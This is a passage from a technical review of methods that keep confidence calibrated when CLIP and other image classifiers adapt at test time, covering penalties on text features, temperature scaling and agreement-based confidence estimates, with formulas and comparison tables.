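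The same objective also worked inside DynaPrompt, a variant of TPT that carries a store of prompts from one image to the next, which brings back the risk of accumulating errors. Average ECE over nine datasets fell from 13.62 to 4.04, and ECE fell on every dataset, so the improvement in calibration is convincing. Average accuracy rose from 64.22% to 65.51%, but most of that gain comes from repairing a failure on EuroSAT, where accuracy rose from 35.91% to 45.32%. The DynaPrompt baseline there, which is Choi and colleagues' own replication, was less accurate than unadapted CLIP (41.3%). On the other eight datasets, the average gain was 0.27 points, and accuracy fell on four of them.

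With a starting prompt already trained on labelled images using CoOp, an older prompt-learning method, TPT's ECE was 18.36 and the new objective's was 4.63, at the same accuracy. The new objective needs no labels and, like TPT, takes one gradient step per image on a set of augmented views, so it should run at about the same speed as TPT.

### Choosing among the losses

Choosing a loss for adapting CLIP to single images is fairly simple, because Choi and colleagues compared their objective with TPT on the same datasets and encoder. For a stream of batches, the choice depends first on what the deployed network allows.

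| Method | What it needs beyond Tent | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| COME | nothing | none worth counting |
| EATA-C | a network trained with stochastic depth, some ordinary unlabelled images | about two thirds more forward passes, a third fewer backward passes |
| Ranked entropy minimization | images that can be partly masked | a forward pass for each masking level |
| MIRA | access to the final layer, several settings | about half as much run time again as Tent, and more memory |

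These methods adapt on batches, and networks with batch normalization fail when images arrive one at a time because the normalization statistics are computed from a single image. Changing the loss would not solve this problem. Using a ResNet-50 on images with heavy Gaussian noise, Tan and colleagues found that Tent with a batch size of 1 reached 0.1% accuracy, compared with 2.2% for the unadapted model. Adapting on a sliding window of the last 64 images raised accuracy to 29.5%.

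Long streams separate the losses more clearly than short ones. In Tan and colleagues' run through 15 corruptions without resets, CoTTA's ECE on the ResNet rose from 3.6 points on the first corruption to 35.9 on the last, although CoTTA does not minimize entropy directly. EATA's rose from 10.5 to 13.9, while EATA-C's fell from 7.1 to 3.9. The corruptions differ in difficulty, so these changes are not all drift, but CoTTA's rise is too large and steady for difficulty alone to explain. The researchers also adapted a segmentation network, which labels every pixel of a street scene, to ten rounds of fog, night, rain and snow, measuring accuracy but not calibration. EATA-C's score rose from 59.8 in the first round to 62.3 in the last, while Tent's fell from about 57 to 49.

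The long-stream evidence for COME covers accuracy and false-positive rate. Kim and colleagues added MIRA to CoTTA on a continual CIFAR-100-C stream, which lowered ECE from 5.29 to 3.42. In another test with changing conditions, accuracy and ECE improved but negative log-likelihood got worse, so some mistakes must have incurred a higher loss.

The published figures cannot be used to rank the methods, because even the baseline results differ between studies. All four studies below adapted a ViT-B on ImageNet-C. Each cell gives accuracy (%), followed by ECE where the study measured it.

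| New method in the study | Unadapted | Tent | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| COME, added to Tent | 39.8 | 52.8 | 61.2 |
| EATA-C | 39.8 / 7.5 | 53.9 / 8.8 | 66.7 / 5.1 |
| Ranked entropy minimization | 44.2 / 5.3 | 49.0 / 12.6 | 60.8 / 8.7 |
| MIRA, added to Tent | – | 42.0 / 11.4 | 45.2 / 5.3 |

Tent's accuracy ranges from 42% to 54%. Differences in pre-trained weights and resets explain some of this range, but not all of it. Tan et al. and Kim et al. both report 17.9% accuracy for an unadapted ResNet-50, but Tent reached 43.1% with an ECE of 8.5 in one study and 36.6% with an ECE of 4.8 in the other. Such differences are larger than most of the improvements from the new losses.

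Accuracy can be compared across two studies, because Zhang and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both ran EATA on a ViT-B with an unadapted accuracy of 39.8%, through all 15 corruptions without resets. EATA with COME's loss reached 66.3%, and EATA-C reached 66.7%. Although the two methods reached nearly the same accuracy, their reported gains over EATA were 1.1 and 4.1 points, because EATA itself scored 65.2% in the COME study and 62.6% in the EATA-C study. An operator choosing between them would need to run both from the same weights on the same stream and search for a learning rate for each, since the best value for one loss can be a hundred times too small for another.

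## Spreading class text features during prompt tuning

The objective that Choi and colleagues proposed in August 2026 removes TPT's entropy loss. Some earlier methods keep that loss and add a penalty on the text features, the vectors that CLIP's text encoder produces for the class names. The idea for this penalty came from comparing untuned prompts.

### Prompts with similar accuracy and different calibration

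Yoon and colleagues ran unadapted CLIP with 80 prompts written by CLIP's developers, such as "a photo of a nice {class}" and "a tattoo of the {class}". Prompts with almost the same accuracy could differ markedly in ECE. The prompt does not affect the image vector, so the researchers looked for the cause in the text features. In two-dimensional plots, the text features from a poorly calibrated prompt formed one cluster regardless of class, while those from well-calibrated prompts were spread out and grouped by class.

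To put a number on this, Yoon and colleagues defined the average text feature dispersion (ATFD). With $t_k$ for the text feature of class k and K classes, it is the mean distance from the centre of all the features:

$$\bar t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} t_k, \qquad \text{ATFD} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert \bar t - t_k\rVert_2$$

Two classes whose unit-length features have a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a dispersion of 0.32. At a similarity of 0.5 it is 0.50.

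For each dataset, the researchers then kept only the prompts within 3 points of the best accuracy and compared dispersion with ECE. The correlation averaged −0.70 for CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder and −0.76 with ViT-B/16. Among prompts of similar accuracy, dispersion therefore accounts for roughly half of the variation in ECE.

*A-TPT* (Ahamed, Miriya Thanthrige and colleagues, 2025) shows the pattern in more detail for five of these prompts, using the common objects of Caltech101 and the ResNet-50 encoder without adaptation. It measures spread by the angle between text features instead of their distance to the centre.

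| Prompt | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Angular distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a {class}" | 83.2 | 5.66 | 0.643 |
| "this is a photo of {class}" | 82.4 | 6.15 | 0.622 |
| "a toy {class}" | 82.8 | 6.65 | 0.600 |
| "there are {class} objects" | 81.1 | 9.25 | 0.543 |
| "the nearest shape in this image is {class}" | 80.1 | 10.84 | 0.461 |

ECE rises at every step as the angle shrinks. But accuracy also falls by 3 points over the same rows, and Yoon and colleagues picked these prompts for their good or bad calibration, so the table illustrates the correlation without adding evidence for it.

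Computing dispersion requires only the prompt and the class names, so it can be done before the first image arrives. Dispersion also depends largely on the prompt's wording rather than on the particular class names. Yoon and colleagues ranked 300 prompts by their dispersion on ImageNet's class names and again on those of other datasets, and the rankings had an average correlation of 0.92.

### C-TPT: rewarding dispersion during tuning

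C-TPT, short for calibrated test-time prompt tuning, subtracts the dispersion from TPT's loss:

$$L = L_{TPT} - \lambda\,\text{ATFD}$$

The rest of the method is the same as in TPT. The weight λ is 50 for ImageNet and the ten specialized datasets, and 20 for the four shifted ImageNet variants. Yoon and colleagues chose 50 after plotting results on validation images from several datasets, where both dispersion and ECE stopped changing at about that value. This choice relied on labelled data, although the method needs no labels at test time.

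Each cell gives average accuracy (%) and then ECE.

| Encoder and datasets | Unadapted | TPT | C-TPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, eleven datasets | 63.7 / 4.43 | 65.0 / 11.6 | 64.8 / 5.13 |
| ViT-B/16, four ImageNet variants | 57.2 / 5.04 | 59.9 / 12.0 | 59.6 / 5.82 |
| ResNet-50, eleven datasets | 55.9 / 5.61 | 57.7 / 11.7 | 57.8 / 6.20 |
| ResNet-50, four ImageNet variants | 40.6 / 7.46 | 43.5 / 16.7 | 42.8 / 12.1 |

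C-TPT removed about 90% of the calibration error that TPT had added in the first three rows, and half of it in the last. Accuracy fell slightly. C-TPT's average ECE was never lower than the unadapted model's, though with ViT-B/16 its ECE was lower on five of the eleven datasets (aircraft, cars, pets, human actions and Caltech101). Its ECE was clearly higher on textures (11.9 against 8.5) and satellite images (13.2 against 7.4). C-TPT had a lower average ECE than TPT with a temperature fitted to labelled ImageNet images.

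### Why more dispersion should raise confidence

There is something odd about this success. Suppose we move every text feature away from the centre by the same factor c, so that $t_k' = \bar t + c\,(t_k - \bar t)$, and leave aside that CLIP rescales every vector to length 1. For an image vector v, the difference between the similarities of two classes becomes

$$v\cdot t_i' - v\cdot t_j' = c\,\bigl(v\cdot t_i - v\cdot t_j\bigr).$$

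Spreading the class text features evenly by a factor c multiplies every gap between logits by c, just as dividing the temperature by c would. This sharpens predictions, which TPT already makes too sharp.

One possible explanation is that unadapted CLIP is underconfident on some datasets, such as Caltech101. On these datasets, a prompt that crowds the text features together makes the model even less confident, and a prompt that spreads them apart corrects the underconfidence. This would produce a negative correlation between dispersion and ECE that is unrelated to TPT's overconfidence. The published correlations are averages over datasets. Computing them separately for datasets where CLIP starts out overconfident and datasets where it starts out underconfident would test this explanation.

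Text features can also spread in directions that don't matter for a given image. If a text feature moves at right angles to the image vector, its similarity to the image stays the same, and so does its logit. Dispersion alone doesn't distinguish this movement from movement that changes the logit. C-TPT's successors still aim to keep text features apart and differ mainly in the geometry they aim for.

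### O-TPT and A-TPT: right angles and the smallest angle

C-TPT's reward has a loophole. Imagine four classes whose features form two identical pairs at opposite ends of the sphere. The centre lies at the origin, every feature is at distance 1 from it, and dispersion is as high as it can be, yet the classes within each pair are indistinguishable. Sharifdeen, Munir and colleagues (2025), in *O-TPT*, object that C-TPT mostly moves the centre and does not ensure adequate spacing between the individual features. Their penalty works on pairs. With E for the matrix whose rows are the unit-length text features, $EE^\top$ contains all the pairwise cosine similarities, and the loss is

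$$L = L_{TPT} + \lambda\,\lVert EE^\top - I\rVert_2^2,$$

where I is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when all text features are at right angles to each other. The weight is 18, or 2 for the ImageNet variants. O-TPT also applies a Householder transform, a standard operation from linear algebra, to the similarity matrix. Without it, average ECE rises from 4.23 to 4.45.

Sharifdeen and colleagues tuned prompts with TPT on a dataset of flowers and split the images by how similar the tuned text features were to each other. In the half with more similar features, ECE was 16.0 for TPT, 6.0 for C-TPT and 4.8 for O-TPT. In the other half it was 9.5, 4.3 and 3.8. C-TPT and O-TPT therefore reduced ECE more where the features were more similar, which supports the argument. However, TPT's accuracy was 63% in the first half and 79% in the second, so the first half also contained the harder images,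 and a model that sharpens all its predictions will be more overconfident on those regardless of its text features.

With ViT-B/16, O-TPT's average ECE on the eleven datasets was 4.23, lower than C-TPT's 5.13 and the unadapted model's 4.43. On the shifted ImageNet variants, its ECE fell to 4.88, but it lost most of TPT's accuracy gain, reaching 57.8% compared with 59.9% for TPT and 57.2% without adaptation.

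A-TPT aims at the smallest angle instead of all of them. It treats the text features as points on a sphere and seeks the arrangement whose closest pair is as far apart as possible:

$$\max \;\min_{i\neq j}\;\arccos\bigl(t_i^\top t_j\bigr)$$

This is the Tammes problem of packing points on a sphere. Ahamed and colleagues give two reasons for preferring it to orthogonality. ViT-B/16 has 512-dimensional text features, so those of ImageNet's 1,000 classes can't all be orthogonal to each other. When there are few classes, orthogonal features leave part of the sphere unused.

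Both points are correct, but neither seems to matter much. A thousand unit vectors in 512 dimensions can have a root-mean-square cosine similarity as low as 0.03, which is nearly orthogonal. For the ten classes of the EuroSAT satellite image dataset, the best arrangement puts every pair at 96 degrees instead of 90. The practical difference between the methods is which classes the penalty moves. O-TPT pushes on every pair, and hardest on the most similar ones, while A-TPT concentrates on the closest.

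Ahamed and colleagues report lower average ECE than C-TPT and O-TPT, and better calibration than the unadapted model on the shifted variants. On Caltech101, tuning the prompt "there are {class} objects" with their penalty lowered ECE from 9.25 to 2.12 and raised accuracy from 81.1% to 84.1%. This is a large improvement on a bad prompt, but the comparison doesn't show how much of it came from the penalty and how much from TPT's own step.

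### SoC: a weaker push between related classes

The closest pairs of class text features often belong to classes that look alike. EuroSAT includes "annual crop land" and "permanent crop land", which look similar from above, so it is reasonable for a model to be uncertain between them. Fillioux, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *SoC* that forcing the text features of such classes apart replaces this justified uncertainty with confident errors. They grouped O-TPT's wrong predictions on EuroSAT by true and predicted class, and found the model most overconfident on pairs whose text features had been very similar before adaptation.

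Their method, semantic orthogonal calibration, applies a Huber loss to the cosine similarity s of each pair. This loss is quadratic up to a margin δ and linear beyond it:

$$h(s) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}s^2 & s \le \delta \\ \delta\,(s-\tfrac{\delta}{2}) & s > \delta\end{cases} \qquad L = L_{TPT} + \lambda\,\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j} h(s_{ij})$$

The slope of the loss determines how strongly it pushes a pair of class text features apart. The slope of O-TPT's squared penalty is proportional to the pair's similarity s, so it pushes a pair with similarity 0.9 three times as hard as a pair with similarity 0.3. With a Huber loss and δ = 0.4, the slopes for these pairs are 0.4 and 0.3, so the more similar pair gets only 1.33 times the push.

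SoC preserves the relations between classes less than its name suggests. Before applying the loss, Fillioux and colleagues rescale the similarities on each dataset to run from 0 to 1 and set δ at their 20th percentile. About 80% of class pairs then fall on the linear part of the loss and get the same push. The loss still pushes the two kinds of crop land apart, but no harder than most other pairs.

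The theory behind the method is weaker than its results. Fillioux and colleagues state that for any image, confidence is at least

$$\frac{1}{1+(K-1)\exp(-\alpha(1-\mu))},$$

where μ is the largest similarity between two text features and α is 1/τ, about 100. On this account, O-TPT lowers μ more than SoC and therefore raises the floor under confidence. But the proof covers only an image vector that coincides with one of the text features. An image vector at right angles to every text feature gives all classes the same logit, and its confidence is 1/K. The bound therefore fails for images in general, although its direction agrees with the argument above that spreading features sharpens predictions.

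Fillioux and colleagues tested mainly with ViT-L/14, a larger image encoder than the earlier papers had used.

| Method | Accuracy, eleven datasets (%) | ECE | Accuracy, four ImageNet variants (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 71.1 | 5.1 | 70.0 | 4.4 |
| TPT | 72.0 | 14.9 | 72.9 | 14.2 |
| C-TPT | 72.1 | 10.0 | 72.0 | 12.6 |
| O-TPT | 71.4 | 7.7 | 71.3 | 9.9 |
| SoC | 72.3 | 5.4 | 71.3 | 8.4 |

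With the larger encoder, C-TPT removed only half of the calibration error that TPT added on the eleven datasets, and a sixth of it on the variants. Poor tuning may explain part of this, because C-TPT and O-TPT used the loss weights from their original papers, which had used smaller encoders. SoC is clearly the best of the four adapted models, though EuroSAT accounts for more than half of its lead over O-TPT in ECE (3.2 against 17.7 on that dataset). EuroSAT is where one would expect the argument about related classes to apply. On the shifted variants, SoC's ECE is still almost twice the unadapted model's.

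A second gradient step raised ECE from 10.0 to 14.4 for C-TPT, from 7.7 to 10.8 for O-TPT and from 5.4 to 6.6 for SoC, and slightly lowered accuracy for each, so a single step is the better choice with these penalties. SoC also needs less computation than O-TPT when there are many classes. With 1,000 classes, its penalty takes 1.5 billion arithmetic operations, compared with 6.5 billion for O-TPT, mostly because it omits the Householder transform.

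### D-TPT: evening out the coordinates

*D-TPT* (Han and Hwang, 2025) presents a method with about the same low dispersion as plain TPT but a far lower ECE. If dispersion caused good calibration, this method should be badly calibrated.

Han and Hwang first examined the individual coordinates of CLIP's vectors. In the text features of every class, one coordinate is far larger than the rest, and a different coordinate dominates the image vectors. This mismatch accounts for much of the modality gap, the distance between the regions where CLIP places images and texts. Masking either coordinate changes the predictions much more than masking an ordinary one. When they replaced the dominant text coordinate with its average over the classes, average ECE fell for both unadapted CLIP and TPT.

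D-TPT therefore discourages text features that rely on a few coordinates. It applies a softmax across the coordinates of each text feature, as if they were logits, and penalizes the distance of the result from the uniform distribution U:

$$L = L_{TPT} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} D_{KL}\bigl(\text{softmax}(t_k)\,\|\,U\bigr)$$

Each class contributes separately to the penalty, so it includes no term for the distance between classes. The weight λ is 100,000 for every dataset and encoder. It multiplies a penalty of only about 0.001, because nearly all the coordinates of a unit vector with 512 entries are close to zero, which makes their softmax almost uniform already.

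Han and Hwang explain the effect through the logit range, the gap between the highest and lowest logit. TPT pulls the text feature nearest to the image even closer and pushes the others away, which widens the range and raises confidence. D-TPT moves the text features mostly in directions that preserve their order of similarity to the image, and brings them all somewhat closer to it. Consistent with this, D-TPT had a smaller logit range and a higher average logit than TPT. Han and Hwang acknowledge that their geometric argument uses one image vector, whereas TPT's loss averages several views.

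The resulting confidences stay close to those of the unadapted model. This helps on textures, where TPT adds much overconfidence, but not on car models, which Han and Hwang present as a failure case. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, plain TPT improved calibration on car models, and a penalty that preserves the unadapted confidences loses that benefit.

### The penalties compared under equal conditions

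The 2025 and 2026 papers both reran the older methods with ViT-B/16 on the same eleven datasets, so each published result can be checked against two independent repetitions. Each cell gives accuracy (%) and ECE. The first column comes from the paper that introduced each method, with the first two rows taken from Yoon and colleagues. The second column comes from Han and Hwang, and the third from Fillioux and colleagues.

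| Method | Original paper | 2025 rerun | 2026 rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 63.7 / 4.43 | 63.8 / 4.25 | 63.9 / 4.2 |
| TPT | 65.0 / 11.6 | 65.1 / 11.42 | 65.2 / 11.2 |
| C-TPT | 64.8 / 5.13 | 64.5 / 4.97 | 64.6 / 5.0 |
| O-TPT | 64.4 / 4.23 | 64.0 / 4.78 | 64.0 / 4.8 |
| D-TPT | 64.7 / 4.18 | – | – |
| SoC | 64.6 / 4.3 | – | – |

The numbers agree much better than those for adaptation on image streams, except for O-TPT, whose calibration improvement over unadapted CLIP did not appear in either rerun. In both reruns, O-TPT was slightly worse calibrated than unadapted CLIP and only 0.1 points more accurate, despite needing a backward pass on every image.

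D-TPT and SoC keep between half and two thirds of TPT's accuracy gain, and their ECE matches the unadapted model's within the noise. D-TPT's ECE varied by 0.16 between random seeds. The table's results for these methods come only from the two teams that developed them, and O-TPT's history is a reason to wait for an independent rerun before trusting differences of a few tenths.

On the shifted ImageNet variants, Han and Hwang found a plainer trade of accuracy for calibration:

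| Method, ViT-B/16 | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 57.19 | 4.93 |
| TPT | 60.24 | 11.77 |
| C-TPT | 58.33 | 5.42 |
| O-TPT | 58.48 | 5.14 |
| D-TPT | 57.87 | 3.83 |

TPT gains 3 points of accuracy, but adding any of the three penalties cuts that gain by more than half. C-TPT's accuracy in this rerun is 1.3 points below the 59.6% its developers reported. D-TPT has the best ECE and the smallest gain, 0.7 points. With the ResNet-50 encoder, however, D-TPT kept most of TPT's gain on the variants, and its ECE of 8.05 was worse than the unadapted model's 7.19.

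### What a single optimizer step does with a penalty

Three geometries for the class text features (far from the centre, at right angles, even across coordinates) lead to nearly the same ECE. This suggests a shared cause, possibly the optimizer.

TPT and the penalized versions all take their one step with AdamW, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its size. On the first step that estimate is the size of the gradient itself. If the running averages restart with each image, then with learning rate η and gradient g, every coordinate of the prompt changes by about

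$$-\eta\,\frac{g}{|g|} = -\eta\,\text{sign}(g), \qquad \eta = 0.005.$$

The prompt moves the same distance whatever the size of the gradient, so even a penalty with a large weight can only change the direction of the entropy step. It reverses the step in coordinates where its gradient is larger than the entropy gradient and has the opposite sign. The more coordinates it reverses, the less of the step goes toward lower entropy.

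This would explain why Yoon and colleagues saw ECE and dispersion level off as λ grew, since a larger weight changes little once the penalty determines nearly all the signs. It would also explain why better calibration usually came with a smaller accuracy gain from TPT, since both follow from taking a smaller part of the entropy step. And it weakens the part of SoC's analysis that rests on the size of O-TPT's gradient, because the step depends only on the balance between class pairs, not on the gradient's overall size.

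The explanation can't be complete, because D-TPT and SoC have lower ECE and higher accuracy than O-TPT on the eleven datasets. The direction of the penalty must matter too. Two controls that take little compute would show how much: TPT with a smaller learning rate, and a step on the penalty alone. If a shorter entropy step reached the same accuracy and ECE as C-TPT, spreading the text features would have contributed little to C-TPT's result.

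### The starting prompt

With every penalty, tuning usually starts from the prompt "a photo of a". Yoon and colleagues repeated their main experiment with ViT-B/16 from other starting prompts. CoOp learns its prompt from labelled ImageNet images, and CoCoOp, its successor, also adjusts the prompt to each image. The ensemble averages the logits from four similar hand-written prompts. Each table cell gives average accuracy (%) and ECE on the eleven datasets.

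| Starting prompt | Unadapted | TPT | C-TPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a" | 63.7 / 4.43 | 65.0 / 11.6 | 64.8 / 5.13 |
| "an example of" | 62.0 / 5.05 | 64.4 / 10.9 | 65.9 / 4.85 |
| "a photo of the cool" | 61.6 / 4.94 | 65.0 / 12.1 | 65.2 / 7.34 |
| Ensemble of four | 64.2 / 5.82 | 65.5 / 9.91 | 65.8 / 4.62 |
| CoOp | 63.5 / 5.25 | 64.8 / 18.1 | 64.3 / 9.75 |
| CoCoOp | 64.3 / 4.20 | 64.9 / 4.35 | 64.7 / 3.68 |

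TPT's ECE ranges from 4.35 to 18.1 depending on the starting prompt, a larger difference than any of the penalties makes from a fixed start. C-TPT lowers ECE in every row, and in three of the six its ECE is below the unadapted model's. But from a CoOp prompt its ECE is still 9.75, and its successors only partly fix this. In Han and Hwang's rerun, also from a CoOp prompt, O-TPT reached 7.80 and D-TPT 6.96, with D-TPT's accuracy within 0.1 points of the unadapted model's. Choi and colleagues' objective did better from a CoOp prompt than any of these three penalties.

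The starting prompt's calibration is a weak predictor of how TPT will change it. The ensemble has the highest ECE before adaptation and the second-lowest after TPT. CoOp's unadapted ECE is 5.25, close to that of "an example of", and TPT more than triples CoOp's ECE.

Small changes in prompt wording can help as much as adding a penalty. Han and Hwang also tried "a picture of a" in place of "a photo of a". Without any adaptation, the new prompt gave an accuracy of 64.50% and an ECE of 4.11. In the same study, this was better on both measures than O-TPT from the standard prompt and close to D-TPT. But nobody can know without labels that "picture" is the better word. An operator with a few hundred labelled images should first compare a handful of prompts on the unadapted model.

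Labels also make the choice of method less important. Fillioux and colleagues trained CoOp prompts on two or four labelled images per class and used them as starting points for test-time tuning of ViT-L/14. TPT's accuracy rose from 72.0% to 76.0% with two images per class and 80.2% with four, far more than any test-time step adds. SoC's ECE stayed between 5.4 and 6.3 throughout, but with four images per class its accuracy was 78.0%, 2.2 points below TPT's.

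Two methods try to improve the initial prompt without labelled images from the task. *Prompting without Panic* (2025) starts from prompts that include class attributes supplied by a language model, and reports an average ECE of 4.11, compared with 11.7 for TPT. The method also adds a penalty on the prompts, so this result doesn't show how much the better initial prompts help on their own. The best penalties reach about the same ECE when starting from "a photo of a".

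Flatness-aware pretraining, from 2026, prepares the prompt before any test image arrives by looking for a point where small changes to the prompt barely affect the loss. This makes sense because the optimizer moves each coordinate of the prompt by a fixed 0.005 on every image, so it is safest to start where such a move hardly changes the predictions. CoCoOp's prompts may happen to lie at such a point, which would explain TPT's low ECE in the last row of the table, but the results above don't test that.

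### Methods without a tunable prompt

The penalties only work if the text features change during adaptation. They have also been applied to other kinds of prompt tuning, with varying success. Yoon and colleagues added C-TPT to PromptAlign, which also aligns the distribution of the test image's features, and average ECE fell only from 9.83 to 8.19. Sharifdeen and colleagues added O-TPT to a model with MaPLe prompts, which act on both encoders. ECE on ten datasets fell from 6.94 to 4.11, while accuracy fell from 65.75% to 65.05%.

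TPS, which shifts the text features directly, could use the same penalties in principle. TDA and MTA could not, because they leave the text features fixed and change how the images are processed. Tent on an ordinary network could not use them either, because it freezes the final layer's weight matrix, which has one row per class and plays the role of the text features. For these methods, the remaining option is to correct the probabilities after adaptation.

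## Correcting confidence after adaptation

A post-hoc correction changes a model's outputs but not its adapted parameters, so it works with any adaptation method. Most corrections divide the logits by a temperature, which does not reduce accuracy, whereas the penalties on text features remove part of TPT's accuracy gain. Choosing the temperature is hard when the new data have no labels.

### One temperature for all inputs

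Guo and colleagues choose T by minimizing the negative log-likelihood on labelled examples:

$$T^* = \arg\min_{T>0}\; -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_{i,y_i}(T)$$

With $p_{i,k}(T)$ for the softmax probability of class k for input i at temperature T, setting the derivative to zero gives the condition

$$\sum_{i}z_{i,y_i} = \sum_i\sum_k p_{i,k}(T)\,z_{i,k}.$$

The left side is the sum of the true classes' logits, and the right side is what that sum would be on average if the model's probabilities were right. Raising T lowers the right side, so at most one temperature makes the two sides equal.

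Suppose an adapted model produces the logits 4, 2 and 0 for each of 1,000 inputs. The first class is correct for 665 inputs, the second for 245 and the third for 90, so the average logit of the true class is 3.15. The condition then holds at T = 2, which lowers confidence from 0.867 to 0.665, equal to the accuracy.

This temperature is no longer correct if the data or the model changes. If the images become noisier and the three shares change to 500, 300 and 200, the correct temperature is 4.3. The old one still gives a confidence of 0.665, although only half of the predictions are now correct. If further entropy steps instead double the logits to 8, 4 and 0 without changing any prediction, the correct temperature is 4, and the old one leaves confidence 20 points above accuracy. A temperature fitted before adaptation also fails, because adaptation changes the logits.

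In Yoon and colleagues' tests, TPT with a temperature fitted to labelled ImageNet images was worse calibrated than C-TPT. Jiang and colleagues applied a temperature fitted on source data to five methods of adapting CLIP, and it cut average ECE by between a fifth and two thirds. But the temperature was far too low for TPS on the EuroSAT satellite images, leaving an ECE of 33.9 points, and too high for TDA on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions, where it raised ECE from 1.5 to 11.0.

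A temperature fitted to clean data can fail to correct overconfidence on image streams. Nam and colleagues fitted one on validation images from the training distribution and applied it to Tent on CIFAR-10-C. The corrected ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 77.1% and an ECE of 22.7 points. A model with the same accuracy and a confidence of 1 on every prediction would have an ECE of 22.9 points, so the network's confidence was probably still close to 1 on nearly every image. When a classifier is right on nearly all clean images, high confidence is well calibrated on them, and a temperature fitted to those images preserves it.

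An operator who can label some recent inputs can avoid both problems by fitting T to the adapted model's outputs and refitting it from time to time. This takes few labels because there is only one number to fit. With 200 labels, the fitted temperature in the example with logits 4, 2 and 0 has a standard error of about 11%. An error of that size changes confidence by about 3 percentage points.

### Choosing a temperature without labels for the new data

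TransCal, a method from 2020, reuses labelled source data but gives more weight to the examples that resemble the new data. It relies on the identity

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\ell(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[w(x)\,\ell(x,y)], \qquad w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{source}}(x)},$$

where ℓ is any measure of error. If 10% of the source images show fog and 50% of the new ones do, each foggy source image gets a weight of 5 and each clear one a weight of 0.56. The identity requires that an image of a given appearance has the same distribution of true classes in both datasets, and that the source contains every kind of image that occurs in the new data. Sensor noise that never appears in the source data breaks the second condition, because there is nothing to give more weight to.

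PseudoCal needs no source data. It mixes pairs of unlabelled new images, labels each mixture with the class the model predicts for the image with more weight, and fits a temperature to the mixtures as if these labels were true. Mixtures of two classes are hard to classify, so the model gets some of them wrong, and these errors stand in for its errors on real images. But if the model has collapsed and predicts "ship" for every image, it will also predict "ship" for every mixture. All its predictions will then match the labels, and the fit will not reveal the problem.

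A temperature can also come from an estimate of accuracy. Kim, Sun and colleagues, in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, estimate the accuracy of adapted models from how often pairs of them predict the same class. Earlier work had found that if one plots many models' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on source data, after passing both through the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ, the points often lie close to a line. The rates at which pairs of models agree often follow nearly the same line, and measuring agreement takes no labels. The estimate has four steps:

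1. Adapt several models, or several copies of one model with different learning rates or batch sizes, on both the source data and the new data.
2. Measure how often each pair agrees on each dataset.
3. Fit a line with slope a and intercept b to the transformed agreement rates.
4. Measure each model's source accuracy with labels, and estimate its accuracy on the new data as

$$\widehat{\text{acc}}_{\text{new}} = \Phi\bigl(a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{source}})+b\bigr).$$

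With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0, a model with 95% accuracy on source data would have about 79% on the new data.

Without adaptation, the points can be far from any line. For models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on images with Gaussian noise, a line explained 39% of the variation in accuracy and 18% of the variation in agreement. After Tent, it explained nearly all of both, and the average error of the estimate fell from 12.0 to 2.3 points. On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, the fits improved less, to 79% for accuracy and 67% for agreement, so the estimate would be less reliable there.

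Kim and colleagues suggest why adaptation helps. Suppose two classes form Gaussian clouds with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. A linear classifier with weights θ then has an accuracy of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta}}\right).$$

If the new data only multiply the means by α and the standard deviations by γ, the fraction inside Φ is multiplied by α/γ for every classifier, which gives a line with slope α/γ. Adaptation brought the class means and covariances of clean and noisy images into almost the same directions in the features before the final layer, so they differed mainly in scale. This explains the line for accuracy, but there is no comparable proof that agreement follows the same line.

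An operator can adjust the temperature T until mean confidence equals the estimated accuracy. If every input has logits of 4, 2 and 0 and the estimate is 60%, T is 2.6. Any error in the estimate carries over to mean confidence, so the 2.3-point error above would remain as a signed gap between mean confidence and true accuracy. The procedure corrects only the average, so errors of opposite sign in different bins would remain. An operator can also use the adapted copies to pick the settings with the highest estimated accuracy. On CIFAR-10-C, this led to models with accuracy within 1 point of the best model's.

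### SICL: agreement across changes of style

A single temperature suits a fixed model on fixed data. For streams where the model and data both change, Nam and colleagues propose SICL (style invariance as a correctness likelihood), which replaces the softmax confidence with the share of slightly altered copies of an input that get the same predicted class. SICL assumes that an image consists of content, which determines its class, and style, such as lighting or texture, which should not affect the prediction.

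The style changes happen inside the network. For each channel of the feature map f after an early layer, compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the image. Then disturb both with random noise ε and rebuild the feature map:

$$f' = (\sigma+\delta\varepsilon_\sigma)\,\frac{f-\mu}{\sigma} + (\mu+\delta\varepsilon_\mu),$$

where δ is the spread of μ within the current batch. The rest of the network classifies the altered map. After 20 such copies, $\gamma^{style}$ is the share that kept the original predicted class.

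A collapsed model would pass this test perfectly, because it predicts the same class for everything. SICL therefore also makes 20 copies with noise on the normalized part, $(f-\mu)/\sigma$, which destroys content. A sound model should often change its prediction on these copies. With $\gamma^{content}$ for the share that keep the original class anyway, the confidence is

$$\hat p = (1-\gamma^{content})\,\gamma^{style}.$$

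If 18 of 20 style copies keep the class and 18 of 20 content copies change it, the confidence is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A model that always predicts "ship" gets a confidence of 0.

Monte Carlo dropout, an older approach, averages a network's predictions over repeated runs, each with a random part of its units switched off (20 runs and 30% of units in these experiments). Nam and colleagues argue that this tests the wrong thing because it removes information about the content. On CIFAR-10-C, the distance between an image's features and the centre of its class changed much more under dropout than under style noise. In a separate test, adding noise to the content gave calibration errors more than four times as high as adding noise to the style. Dropout can also change the predicted class and lower accuracy, while SICL keeps the adapted model's prediction.

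The table gives ECE after each correction for a ResNet-50 adapted with Tent. The test stream had either one corruption type throughout or types that changed over time.

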